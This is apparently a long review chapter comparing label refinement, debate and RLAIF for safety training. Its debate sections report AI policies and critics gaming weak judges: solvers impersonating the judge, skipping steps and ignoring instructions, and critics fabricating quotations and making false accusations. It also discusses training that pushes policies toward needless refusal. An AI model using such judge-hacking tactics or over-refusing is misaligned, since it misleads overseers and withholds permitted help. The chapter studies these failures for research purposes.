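Self-critique assumes that a model can improve a particular answer when asked. Iterative label refinement instead relies on the fact that a model trained on flawed examples often does better than the examples. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used this to repair a dataset of *demonstrations*, which are prompts with answers for the policy to imitate.

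In each round, the researchers split the dataset in half and trained one model on each half. Each model then answered the prompts in the other half, because on its own half it would tend to repeat the errors it had just learned. A judge compared each new answer with the existing one, and the new answer replaced the old one if the judge preferred it, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round. Finally, the researchers trained a fresh model on the updated data.

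When the researchers replaced answers without first comparing the old and new ones, results got worse on every task. Ye and colleagues argue that the data improves as long as the judge is right more than half the time, but this is only true if the new answers are about as good as the old ones. If the new answer is better for 20 prompts and worse for 80, a judge that is right 70% of the time makes 14 good replacements and 24 bad ones. The same arithmetic applies to a filter for self-critiqued rewrites, so a developer should estimate how often the rewrites are better before deciding how accurate the filter has to be.

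The researchers imitated unreliable supervision by having a small model write the demonstrations and make the comparisons for a larger one. They tested mathematics with two pairs of models, database queries with one pair, and safe instruction-following with a 2-billion-parameter model supervising a 7-billion-parameter model. Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings. DPO brought little or no improvement over the initial supervised training and sometimes made the model worse.

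The mathematics experiments suggest why. With unreliable labels, DPO needed a large β to keep the policy from exploiting the judge's errors, but this also kept the policy close to its starting point, a model trained on bad demonstrations. Label refinement trains a new model each time, so it can make large corrections without pushing one policy ever further towards the judge's preferences.

The researchers also ran a version in which people wrote 1,000 demonstrations, with a minute or two for each. One person explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps. A worker later replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Label refinement again did better than DPO, but the researchers left unsafe instructions out of this version.

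The safety result therefore rests on the one experiment with small models, and its measure is not very informative. The test combined 300 general questions with 278 safety questions and reported a single win rate against reference answers. For the safety questions, the reference was a one-line refusal. GPT-4o judged which answer best matched the request, and its instructions didn't mention harm, so a harmful answer could have beaten the refusal. Better answers to the general questions would also have raised the win rate without any change in safety. Reporting the two groups separately, and judging answers to the safety questions for harm, would show whether label refinement made the model safer.

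## Using debate to judge answers and to train on them

When a model criticises its own draft, nothing rewards it for finding faults, and some models miss faults or fail to fix them. Debate adds a player that wins by exposing faults and a judge that decides whether they are real. A developer can use the judge's verdicts as labels or rewards. The best evidence that this improves training comes from mathematics problems, and there is much less evidence about harm.

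### Two procedures that share a name

Irving and colleagues define adversarial debate as a game in which two players see a question and each state an answer. The players then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each player has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of multi-agent debate, which has no judge or winner. Several copies of a model answer a question independently, then each reads the others' answers and writes an updated one. After a few rounds, the copies usually agree. With three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 77% for a single copy to 85%. In some cases, the copies reached the right answer even though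 all of them had started with a wrong one.

However, a majority vote among copies that never read one another's work reached 81%, and the margins of error were nearly 4 points, so the extra gain from debating could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues (2024), cited by Kenton and colleagues, later found that multi-agent debate did no better than majority voting on reasoning tasks when both used the same number of model responses.

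The lack of opposition matters for safety because if all three copies accept a harmful answer, such as using a little poison to quiet a dog, none of them has an incentive to object. Du and colleagues found that the copies tended to agree with each other, perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Prompts that made the copies slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

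### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Adversarial debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. A false answer has to fit every fact the judge might check, so the opponent can refute it by finding one that it doesn't fit. In one of their examples, two players can see a picture of a cat and the judge can't. The honest player says that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims that the picture shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. But then there should be more green just above or below the rectangle, so the liar has to invent an explanation for that too. Eventually the players disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player reveals.

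A debate can also settle a question that is too large for the judge to check in full. Suppose a player gives a false count of the primes below about a million. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these must also be false, and the opponent picks a half with a false count. Each round halves the range, so after 20 rounds the players disagree about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

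In the general version of this result from complexity theory, a judge that can only make fast checks can settle any problem in PSPACE if both players play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly.

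Their experiment with handwritten digits gave the argument some support. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it recognised 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest player won only 74.4% of games. Language models can follow the same rule by stating a position before they argue for it.

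The argument depends on several conditions. The judge must be able to check the last disputed point and must follow the evidence even when it contradicts an earlier belief. The players must be about equally capable, because a much stronger player can tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both. Whatever the players reveal to the judge must be genuine, and they can't usefully debate a coin toss if nobody can show the coin. The players must also be free to choose their positions, and even to agree, so that neither has to defend a falsehood.

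Training may go wrong even when all of this holds. Two players that have learned to be honest get no practice at catching lies, so they may forget how, which would make lying a winning strategy again. The honest player may also need too much computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory let the honest player simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest player needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest player that uses exponentially many. This makes the theory more realistic but leaves open whether a language model can judge arguments about harm.

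### A debate about the barking dog

Suppose a developer wants to know whether draft A is acceptable. One player defends it, arguing that most of the advice is sensible and that the user asked for practical help. The critic quotes the suggestion about feeding the dog something and says it would make the dog ill. The judge can find that sentence in the draft. The judge then only has to decide whether making a dog ill counts as harm, which a good constitution should answer. The judge rejects the draft.

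Answer C has no serious fault, but a critic that wins only when the judge rejects an answer will attack it anyway. The critic might claim that the answer tells the user to record the neighbour secretly, which is a crime in many countries. This accusation is specific and sounds legally informed, but it is false, because answer C only suggests keeping a dated log of the barking. A judge that checks the answer won't find the advice, but one that only compares the two speeches may take the legal concern seriously and reject the best of the three answers.

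In training, the defender's reward *r* can be the share of the judge's votes that accept the answer, and the critic then gets 1 − *r*. Here are some invented results with eight votes per debate:

| Answer and attack | Judge | Votes to accept | Defender's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A, true attack | Checks the text | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Answer C, false attack | Checks the text | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
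| Answer C, false attack | Trusts the critic | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The rewards in the last row would train the policy to avoid good advice and the critic to invent accusations. They could also lead to over-refusal, because draft B contains almost nothing for the critic to misquote, so a policy trained with a gullible judge may score best by refusing. Even an attentive judge will accept draft B if it is asked only whether the answer is harmful. The critic can win honestly against draft B only if the judge's instructions also count a needless refusal as a fault.

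### Three ways to train on a debate

The simplest use of debate is to improve labels. The developer shows the judge the answers and the debaters' arguments, then trains the policy on the judge's verdicts, using either DPO or a reward model. The debaters don't need training, although it can help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used DPO to make models better at debating reading-comprehension questions. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with these debaters than with debaters trained only by supervised fine-tuning.

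The same training brought no gain for *consultants*, models that argue for an answer without an opponent. But when two consultants argued for different answers without seeing each other's arguments, the judge was right around 77% of the time, about as often as after a debate. The judge apparently benefited more from hearing a case for each side than from hearing the two sides rebut each other.

Multi-agent debate produces no verdict, but Du and colleagues note that its answers could serve as training data. One way to build preference pairs is to mark a majority answer as chosen and a minority answer as rejected. These pairs can be less reliable than one would expect from a majority vote. Suppose three copies of a model each give a good answer with probability 0.8, independently. A two-to-one split with a good majority has probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, and one with a bad majority has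 probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.096. The majority is right in 80% of the splits, so the label is no more reliable than a single copy's answer. With five copies, the developer can keep only the four-to-one splits, in which the majority is right 98% of the time.

Real copies are not independent, because they share weights and have read one another's answers, so the true figure would be lower. The majority can also be consistently wrong. If two copies refuse the question about the dog and the third writes answer C, training on the majority answer teaches the policy to refuse.

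The developer can train both the defender and the critic by giving them opposed rewards. Training updates their weights after each verdict, so the defender learns to write answers that withstand criticism and the critic learns to find faults. Irving and colleagues proposed a similar method, but their players could choose which side to take. A critic whose reward is 1 − *r* gains whenever the judge rejects an answer, even if the answer is correct.

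### Debate training on mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested opposed rewards on competition-style mathematics problems. They used the known answers only for measurement, not for debate training. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

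In each debate, the policy first writes a solution as the solver. The same policy, with a different prompt, then argues against that solution as the critic. Each role can reason privately, and the judge sees only the problem, the final solution and the critique. The judge votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

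The baseline was RLAIF with the same judge and no critic. For an estimate of the best achievable result, the researchers also trained the policy with *verified rewards*, where a program compares each final answer with the known one. These are the peak accuracies on held-out problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique (debate) | 74.7% |
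| Comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

Debate scored 74.74, compared with 72.63 for RLAIF, which uses an AI judge, and 77.30 for verified rewards. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 points of the 4.67-point gap between RLAIF and verified rewards, or 45%.

The 45% is less certain than the ranking of the methods. It depends on a single run with verified rewards, whose 95% interval has a lower bound of 75.85%. At that lower bound, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

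After peaking, accuracy stayed near its highest level under debate but fell under RLAIF as training continued, even though the judge kept giving higher rewards. A developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability is probably worth more than the extra two points.

Some of the stability may come from slower training, which would delay reward hacking even without debate. Debate ran at a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline at the same low learning rate would make the comparison cleaner.

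### How the judge held up

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here the judge accepts *a* correct solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* correct solutions and *d* wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 69 of them and 29 of the 30 wrong ones. It is right 70% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.06 because it accepts nearly everything.

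The coefficient fell steadily under RLAIF but stayed level for much longer under debate. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

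With a critic, the solver didn't develop the impersonation trick, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out missing steps, which convinced the judge, and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

The critic's standard prompt was to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because the reward favoured rejections. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it soon learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. Instructions are evidently a weak safeguard when the reward favours disobeying them. The researchers call this a fairly mild test, since a fault trained into the weights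 might be harder to remove.

### Keeping the game balanced

Debate training didn't work without restrictions on the critic. In early runs the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Training was stable at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers think that without such restrictions, debate training with current models will lead to judge hacking by default.

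With a weaker judge, debate worked better when an extra round let the solver rebut the critic. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems by itself. The critic then relied on bluffing, fabricating quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Debate still did better than RLAIF. Adding the rebuttal made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level of ordinary debate under the full-strength judge, though the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. In preliminary tests with the full-strength judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference.

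In a preliminary experiment without a critic, pairwise comparison made reward hacking worse. The judge saw two solutions and gave a reward of 1 to the better one and 0 to the other. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would expose the faults in a wrong one, but the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored single solutions, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness. Safety training often uses pairwise labels, so it could have the same problem, although collecting the labels before training gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the judge.

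The critic may also have to improve along with the solver. When Kenton and colleagues used a critic with fixed weights, the results were similar to or worse than those from RLAIF. But they cite a 2026 experiment in which optimising the critic added little. That experiment imitated training by selecting the best of many sampled outputs. The results may differ because selection can only find behaviour that a model already shows fairly often.

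Debate requires more compute and more complicated software than RLAIF. Training takes more steps to reach its peak, and each new solution needs a critique. If one model learns both to write solutions and to critique them, learning one task may interfere with the other, but using separate models would double the memory required.

### When the critic learns to exploit the judge

In a concurrent project that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, researchers also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems under a weaker judge, with less reassuring results. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It condemned correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a version with more turns, the critic would first agree with the solution, then attack it in the final message, when the solver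 could no longer reply.

A solver can keep improving under a judge that rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution receives four times as much reward on average. But a developer who used the verdicts as labels would mark 80% of the correct solutions as wrong. In safety training, such a judge would reject most good advice, and the policy could learn to give less of it.

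The policy in that project, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, could already solve most of its problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, more capable models and short critiques, and both their solver and their critic had room to improve. The two projects differ in too many ways to identify the decisive factor, but critique length is plausibly part of the explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' early runs without word limits also ended with the critic dominating.

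### When a critique helps without training

A developer who only wants better labels can use debaters without training them, which avoids the problem of a critic that learns to cheat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured whether arguments between untrained debaters help a weaker judge label answers correctly. A stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it. Another instance of the same model acted as critic, saying whether it agreed and then giving its reasons. In the baseline, the stronger model defended its solution without a critic. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark.

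The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect answers. The critic improved the score for three of the five pairs of models:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
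| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are consistent with no effect. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting correct answers stayed about the same. A developer would want the same pattern when judging harm, with fewer harmful answers accepted and no more good ones rejected.

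In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. When there was a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said, like the gullible judge in the barking-dog example.

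Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, it is unclear which matters more. A version of the work updated in June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of judge capability.

The judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases, so one critique per answer is enough for labelling, at least with judges like these. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that an extra round helped only a deliberately weakened judge.

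A critic helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge but not Elasky and colleagues' weakest judges. The results may differ because Elasky and colleagues measured labels for a fixed policy, whereas Kenton and colleagues followed a policy that was learning to fool its judge. A critique that adds little at the start may still slow that learning later, so a null result without training doesn't rule out a benefit during training. Better labels at the start also don't guarantee that a trained critic will remain honest.

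### Debates about harmful answers

Lin and colleagues tested debate as a way to score how harmful answers to jailbreak attempts are. Their system first screens out clear refusals, removes garbled text and picks five aspects of safety relevant to the case. A critic then argues that the answer is harmful, and a defender argues that it is less so. The debate runs for a limited number of rounds and stops early if the two reach similar conclusions or start to repeat themselves. A judge reads the exchange and scores the answer from 1 to 10. All three roles can use the same small model, and no role receives a reward.

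The researchers ran the system with four Qwen models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.09 to 0.18 higher than for JailJudge, an earlier system with several AI judges, on the same models. With the 14-billion-parameter model, kappa was 0.73, almost as high as the 0.76 for GPT-4o by itself. At prices from mid-2025, scoring 100,000 answers would have cost about $41 with the debate and $90 with GPT-4o.

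This is good evidence that a small model can judge harm better with a more structured procedure. We can't tell from the comparison with JailJudge how much of the gain came from the argument, since the screening and the choice of safety aspects may also have helped. The experiment also used the verdicts only for evaluation, so the critic couldn't learn which accusations the judge would accept, and no policy could learn which harmful answers the judge would miss.

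Debate can also improve the supervisor in weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model provides the labels for a stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) took this approach and, according to Kenton and colleagues, fine-tuned the weak supervisor on data from debates between strong models. In safety training, the weak model could learn from these arguments to notice harms it would otherwise miss. It could also pick up the strong model's blind spots and then reinforce them with its labels. Kenton and colleagues avoid that risk by keeping the judge fixed, which also prevents the judge from improving.

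No one has shown that the mathematics result carries over to judgements of harm. Kenton and colleagues, writing in August 2026, call transfer to areas without checkable answers the most critical open question, though in their summary for a wider audience they describe debate as a potentially hopeful direction for such tasks. They expect a judge to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments when there is no objective answer. They also don't fully understand why debate protected the judge, so they can't say which features of mathematics the protection depended on.

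Another reason for doubt is that critics had difficulty persuading the judge of the truth. A separate experiment used the known answers to train a critic while the solver stayed fixed. The critic learned fairly well to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. But when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn. A critic that correctly recognises a harmful answer might have the same difficulty convincing a judge.

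Harm could be easier to debate than mathematics in one respect: one quoted sentence from draft A is enough to reject the whole answer. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and exposing a flaw in the solution didn't prove the answer wrong, because a flawed solution can still end with the right number. The advantage for harm applies only when people agree that the quoted sentence is harmful, and human annotators on WildGuardMix agreed only moderately about harm. A debate can't narrow a dispute to a checkable fact if the players disagree about values.

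A developer can test how well a critic identifies harmful answers before training anything. A few hundred hand-labelled answers are enough for a first comparison of the accuracy of the critic, the judge alone and the judge after reading the critique. The test should include good answers with deliberately false attacks, such as the accusation about secretly recording the neighbour. Suppose the set has 100 harmful answers and 300 good ones. If the critique reduces the number of harmful answers accepted from 30 to 10 but raises the number of good answers rejected from 15 to 60, total errors rise from 45 to 70, and a policy trained on those verdicts would probably refuse too much. If the developer also trains the critic, they need to repeat the test at several checkpoints, because a critic that starts out honest may learn to make false accusations.

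## What direct comparisons on SafeRLHF and other benchmarks show

Most of the experiments described so far tested one method at a time, each with its own models, prompts and judge, so we can't use their results to rank RLAIF, self-refinement and debate. Few researchers have compared at least two of these methods for safety using the same starting model and test prompts. Sun and colleagues came closest. They trained one policy by RLAIF and another by a method they call "Self-Refine (Debate)", and compared both with a policy trained by their own new method.

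### Two methods against a third

The researchers started with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, an open-weight chat model without safety training. They took 12,000 training prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published preference data. They trained with DPO for three epochs (passes through the data), with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 48.

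Their own method is a form of self-refinement with a more elaborate critique. After the policy answers a prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predicts what might happen if somebody acted on the answer, then describes how those events would affect different groups of people. For draft A in the barking-dog example, it might predict a sick dog, a vet's bill and a complaint to the police. The policy rewrites its answer using this feedback, and DPO uses the rewrite as the chosen answer. Some rewrites are still harmful. When asked how long a getaway driver should wait during a robbery, the policy urged the user to reconsider but then recommended the shortest possible time.

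For the test, Sun and colleagues drew 100 random prompts each from AdvBench, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. GPT-4o compared two policies' answers to each prompt and picked a winner or declared a tie. These are the win/tie/lose percentages after training:

| Method named in the row | SafeRLHF | AdvBench | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72/22/6 | 33/64/3 | 42/41/17 |
| Self-Refine (Debate) | 57/32/11 | 33/61/6 | 36/43/21 |

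### Whose wins the table counts

The paper is inconsistent about whether a win in the table belongs to the researchers' own policy or to the method named in the row. In the text, the researchers write that the two baselines did about equally well on AdvBench and WildGuardMix, but that on SafeRLHF "RLAIF exhibits stronger performance".

The wins in the table almost certainly belong to the researchers' policy. According to the table's caption, their method had consistently higher win rates, and their other tables use the same layout to show their method beating its rivals. If so, their policy beat RLAIF on 72 of the 100 SafeRLHF prompts and Self-Refine on only 57, which makes RLAIF the weaker baseline and the sentence calling it stronger wrong. If the wins belong to the method in each row instead, RLAIF was the stronger baseline, but the researchers' policy lost to both baselines on all three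 benchmarks and beat RLAIF on only 6 SafeRLHF prompts.

The sentence about RLAIF is probably a mistake, since a high number next to a method's name is easy to misread as that method's score. Someone may instead have swapped the table's two rows, which would make the sentence right and the table wrong. The published version's abstract doesn't settle which is wrong. It reports an average win rate above 70%, which fits the paper's experiments without training but not the trained policies, whose wins average 42% against Self-Refine and 49% against RLAIF. Rerunning the comparison with the researchers' released code could resolve the question, as could a correction from them.

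The same misreading appears on a leaderboard, Wizwand's *Safety Alignment on SafeRLHF*, which lists 72% as RLAIF's own win rate and 57% as Self-Refine's. Its top entry, at 83%, is chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before answering. That was actually the baseline that lost most often.

### How much a 15-point gap can show

Suppose the table is right and the wins belong to the researchers' policy. RLAIF then lost 15 points more often than Self-Refine on SafeRLHF. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the gap is

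$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72\times0.28}{100}+\frac{0.57\times0.43}{100}}\approx 0.067$$

The 95% interval for the gap on SafeRLHF is therefore 15 points, give or take about 13. This narrowly excludes zero, but a standard correction for comparing three benchmarks would make the gap statistically insignificant. The gap was zero on AdvBench and 6 points on WildGuardMix, give or take 13. Averaged across all three, it was 7 points, give or take 8.

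The two sets of results are probably not independent, because the researchers seem to have used the same 100 prompts for both. The margin of error could then be as small as 7 points if their policy beat both baselines on mostly the same prompts, or as large as 16 if it didn't. Only the results for individual prompts would show which figure is closer.

The researchers' policy tied with Self-Refine on 32 SafeRLHF prompts and with RLAIF on 22. Excluding ties, it won 57 of 68 comparisons with Self-Refine (84%) and 72 of 78 with RLAIF (92%). This narrows the gap between the two win rates to 8 points, plus or minus 11.

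Even a precise gap wouldn't show which baseline is better, because the two were never compared directly. Suppose the researchers' policy beat both baselines on the same 57 prompts and beat RLAIF but not Self-Refine on another 15. Self-Refine presumably gave better answers than RLAIF on those 15. But RLAIF could have given better answers than Self-Refine on all of the other 57, and it would then have won a direct comparison by 57 to 15. An Elo scale would rule this out by assuming that a single number captures how good each policy is, but a policy that is good at refusing can be bad at advising.

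The label "Self-Refine (Debate)" is also ambiguous. Sun and colleagues list Self-Refine and multi-agent debate as separate baselines and merge them only in this table. Elsewhere, they describe their method's lead over multi-agent debate as a lead over "direct iterative self-refinement", so they seem to regard debate as a kind of self-refinement. The row may describe a policy trained on the results of multi-agent debate or one trained on ordinary self-refinement, but it provides no evidence about adversarial debate in either case.

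The paper also doesn't specify which model chose between the answers for RLAIF. If the Vicuna policy judged its own answers, while GPT-4o-mini provided the feedback for the researchers' method, some of RLAIF's losses could be due to a weaker judge.

### Why the benchmarks gave different results

Sun and colleagues also tested their method without any training, by running the simulation on live answers and comparing the rewrites with the output of other live methods. These results help to test explanations for the differences between benchmarks. Again, the wins belong to the researchers' method:

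| Policy and opposing method | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, chain-of-thought | 95/4/1 | 83/8/9 | 61/11/28 |
| Vicuna, best-of-N | 95/3/2 | 77/10/13 | 52/17/31 |
| Vicuna, multi-agent debate | 92/6/2 | 76/10/14 | 54/21/25 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain-of-thought | 99/0/1 | 71/6/23 | 55/4/41 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best-of-N | 99/1/0 | 62/20/18 | 52/9/39 |
| GPT-4o-mini, multi-agent debate | 99/1/0 | 61/21/18 | 50/11/39 |

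The trained policies tied on more than 60% of AdvBench prompts. AdvBench requests are blunt, so all the trained policies may have learned to refuse them. Vicuna, which had no safety training, tied on only 3–6% of prompts, which is consistent with this explanation.

GPT-4o-mini already had safety training and presumably refused nearly all of these requests whichever method it used, so most comparisons should have been ties, but the researchers' method won 99% of them. GPT-4o apparently rated refusals that explained the consequences above plain ones. A win on AdvBench can therefore mean a better explanation rather than less harm, and the ties after training may mean only that the policies had learned to refuse in similar ways. Sun and colleagues don't report how many answers were harmful, so we can't tell how much any of the methods reduced harm.

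SafeRLHF mixes minor and severe harms, so it could show more differences between policies that all refuse the worst requests. Confirming this would require results broken down by severity, using the labels that Ji and colleagues provide. Many of the dataset's questions also ask for practical advice, and answers that explain consequences may add more there.

Neither idea explains why RLAIF would do worse than Self-Refine on SafeRLHF in particular, and chance remains a reasonable explanation for the gap. An uncensored model may write two harmful drafts, which leaves the AI judge no safe answer to choose, and this could have hurt RLAIF. But RLAIF should then have done worse on AdvBench too, where the model's drafts are presumably harmful even more often, and the two baselines had the same result there.

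On WildGuardMix, the researchers blame disguised requests for their method's lower win rates. When a user hides a harmful request in a long story, the simulation may follow the story and predict harmless consequences. WildGuardMix also contains harmless prompts, and a random sample would normally include some. A method that looks for bad consequences may find them in these prompts too, and GPT-4o may have marked down the resulting answers. The method lost more often with GPT-4o-mini (39–41%) than with Vicuna (25–31%), although GPT-4o-mini should be better at recognising disguised requests. This is only weak evidence of excessive caution, because the opposing answers also came from a better model. Scoring the harmful and harmless prompts separately would distinguish the two explanations.

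### A similar study with the opposite result

Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, ran a very similar comparison a year earlier. In their method, MATRIX, one model plays the people and objects that an answer would affect, then uses the resulting story to criticise and rewrite the answer. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored model by supervised fine-tuning, using 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared its answers with those from other methods on 100 prompts per benchmark, which included HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions on ten topics. This time, the table's header makes clear that the wins belong to the MATRIX policy:

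| Opponent of the MATRIX policy | HH-RLHF | SafeRLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84/10/6 | 80/9/11 | 84/14/2 | 82/9/9 |
| Critique and revision | 89/6/5 | 81/8/11 | 76/18/6 | 90/4/6 |
| RLAIF | 84/6/10 | 80/5/15 | 71/19/10 | 72/18/10 |
| RLCD | 66/13/21 | 62/20/18 | 44/15/41 | 50/17/33 |

Critique and revision, the self-refinement procedure from Constitutional AI, did almost exactly as well as RLAIF on SafeRLHF. On HarmfulQA, it lost to MATRIX more often than RLAIF did, by 18 percentage points, give or take 11. Averaged over the four benchmarks, MATRIX beat critique and revision 84% of the time and beat RLAIF 77% of the time, a gap of 7 points, give or take 5. RLAIF therefore looks slightly better than self-refinement in these results, but slightly worse in the most likely reading of Sun and colleagues' table. The two studies used different versions of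 self-refinement, and neither difference is large enough to base a choice of method on.

More surprisingly, MATRIX beat the starting model on SafeRLHF about as often as it beat the policies trained by critique and revision or by RLAIF. By this measure, neither method had improved the model, although Bai and colleagues found that each made their policies more harmless according to human raters. A strong opponent may hide moderate improvements, because it still gives the better answer after the baseline has improved. Or the baselines may have been poor versions of their methods. Both comparisons come from papers that propose a new method, and researchers have less reason to tune the methods they hope to beat.

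RLCD, Yang and colleagues' method of generating pairs of answers by giving a model contrasting instructions, did much better than either. MATRIX beat RLCD on 44% of AdvBench prompts and RLAIF on 71%, a gap of 27 ± 13 points. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' own results. How a developer generates the two answers in a pair may matter more than whether a judge or a critique supplies the supervision.

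Pang and colleagues also measured general ability, which Sun and colleagues didn't do for their trained policies. On MT-Bench, the starting model scored 6.99 out of ten and RLAIF scored 6.60. Critique and revision scored 5.46 in one version and 6.92 in another, apparently because the better version was also trained on helpful prompts. A separate experiment with MATRIX data supports this explanation. Training only on harmless answers gave a score of 6.50, and adding helpful data raised it to 6.94. The loss of general ability that comes with safety training, often called the *safety tax*, therefore depends heavily on the mix of data. If a study used helpful prompts for one method but not for the other, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect that mix.

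### Other studies that used two methods

Several other experiments apply two of the methods, or close relatives of them, to one starting model:

| Study | Methods | Result | Why it doesn't settle the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | RLAIF; "Self-Refine (Debate)" | RLAIF probably weaker on SafeRLHF | Common opponent, unclear label |
| Pang and colleagues | RLAIF; critique and revision | RLAIF slightly stronger, mainly on HarmfulQA | Common opponent |
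| Bai and colleagues | Revision, then RLAIF | More harmless after RLAIF than after revision alone | RLAIF started from the revised policy |
| Zhang | Revision, then DPO on AI labels | Less harmful, less helpful | No separate result for each stage |
| Ye and colleagues | DPO on AI comparisons; label refinement | Label refinement better | No critiques, and a score that mixes safety with general quality |
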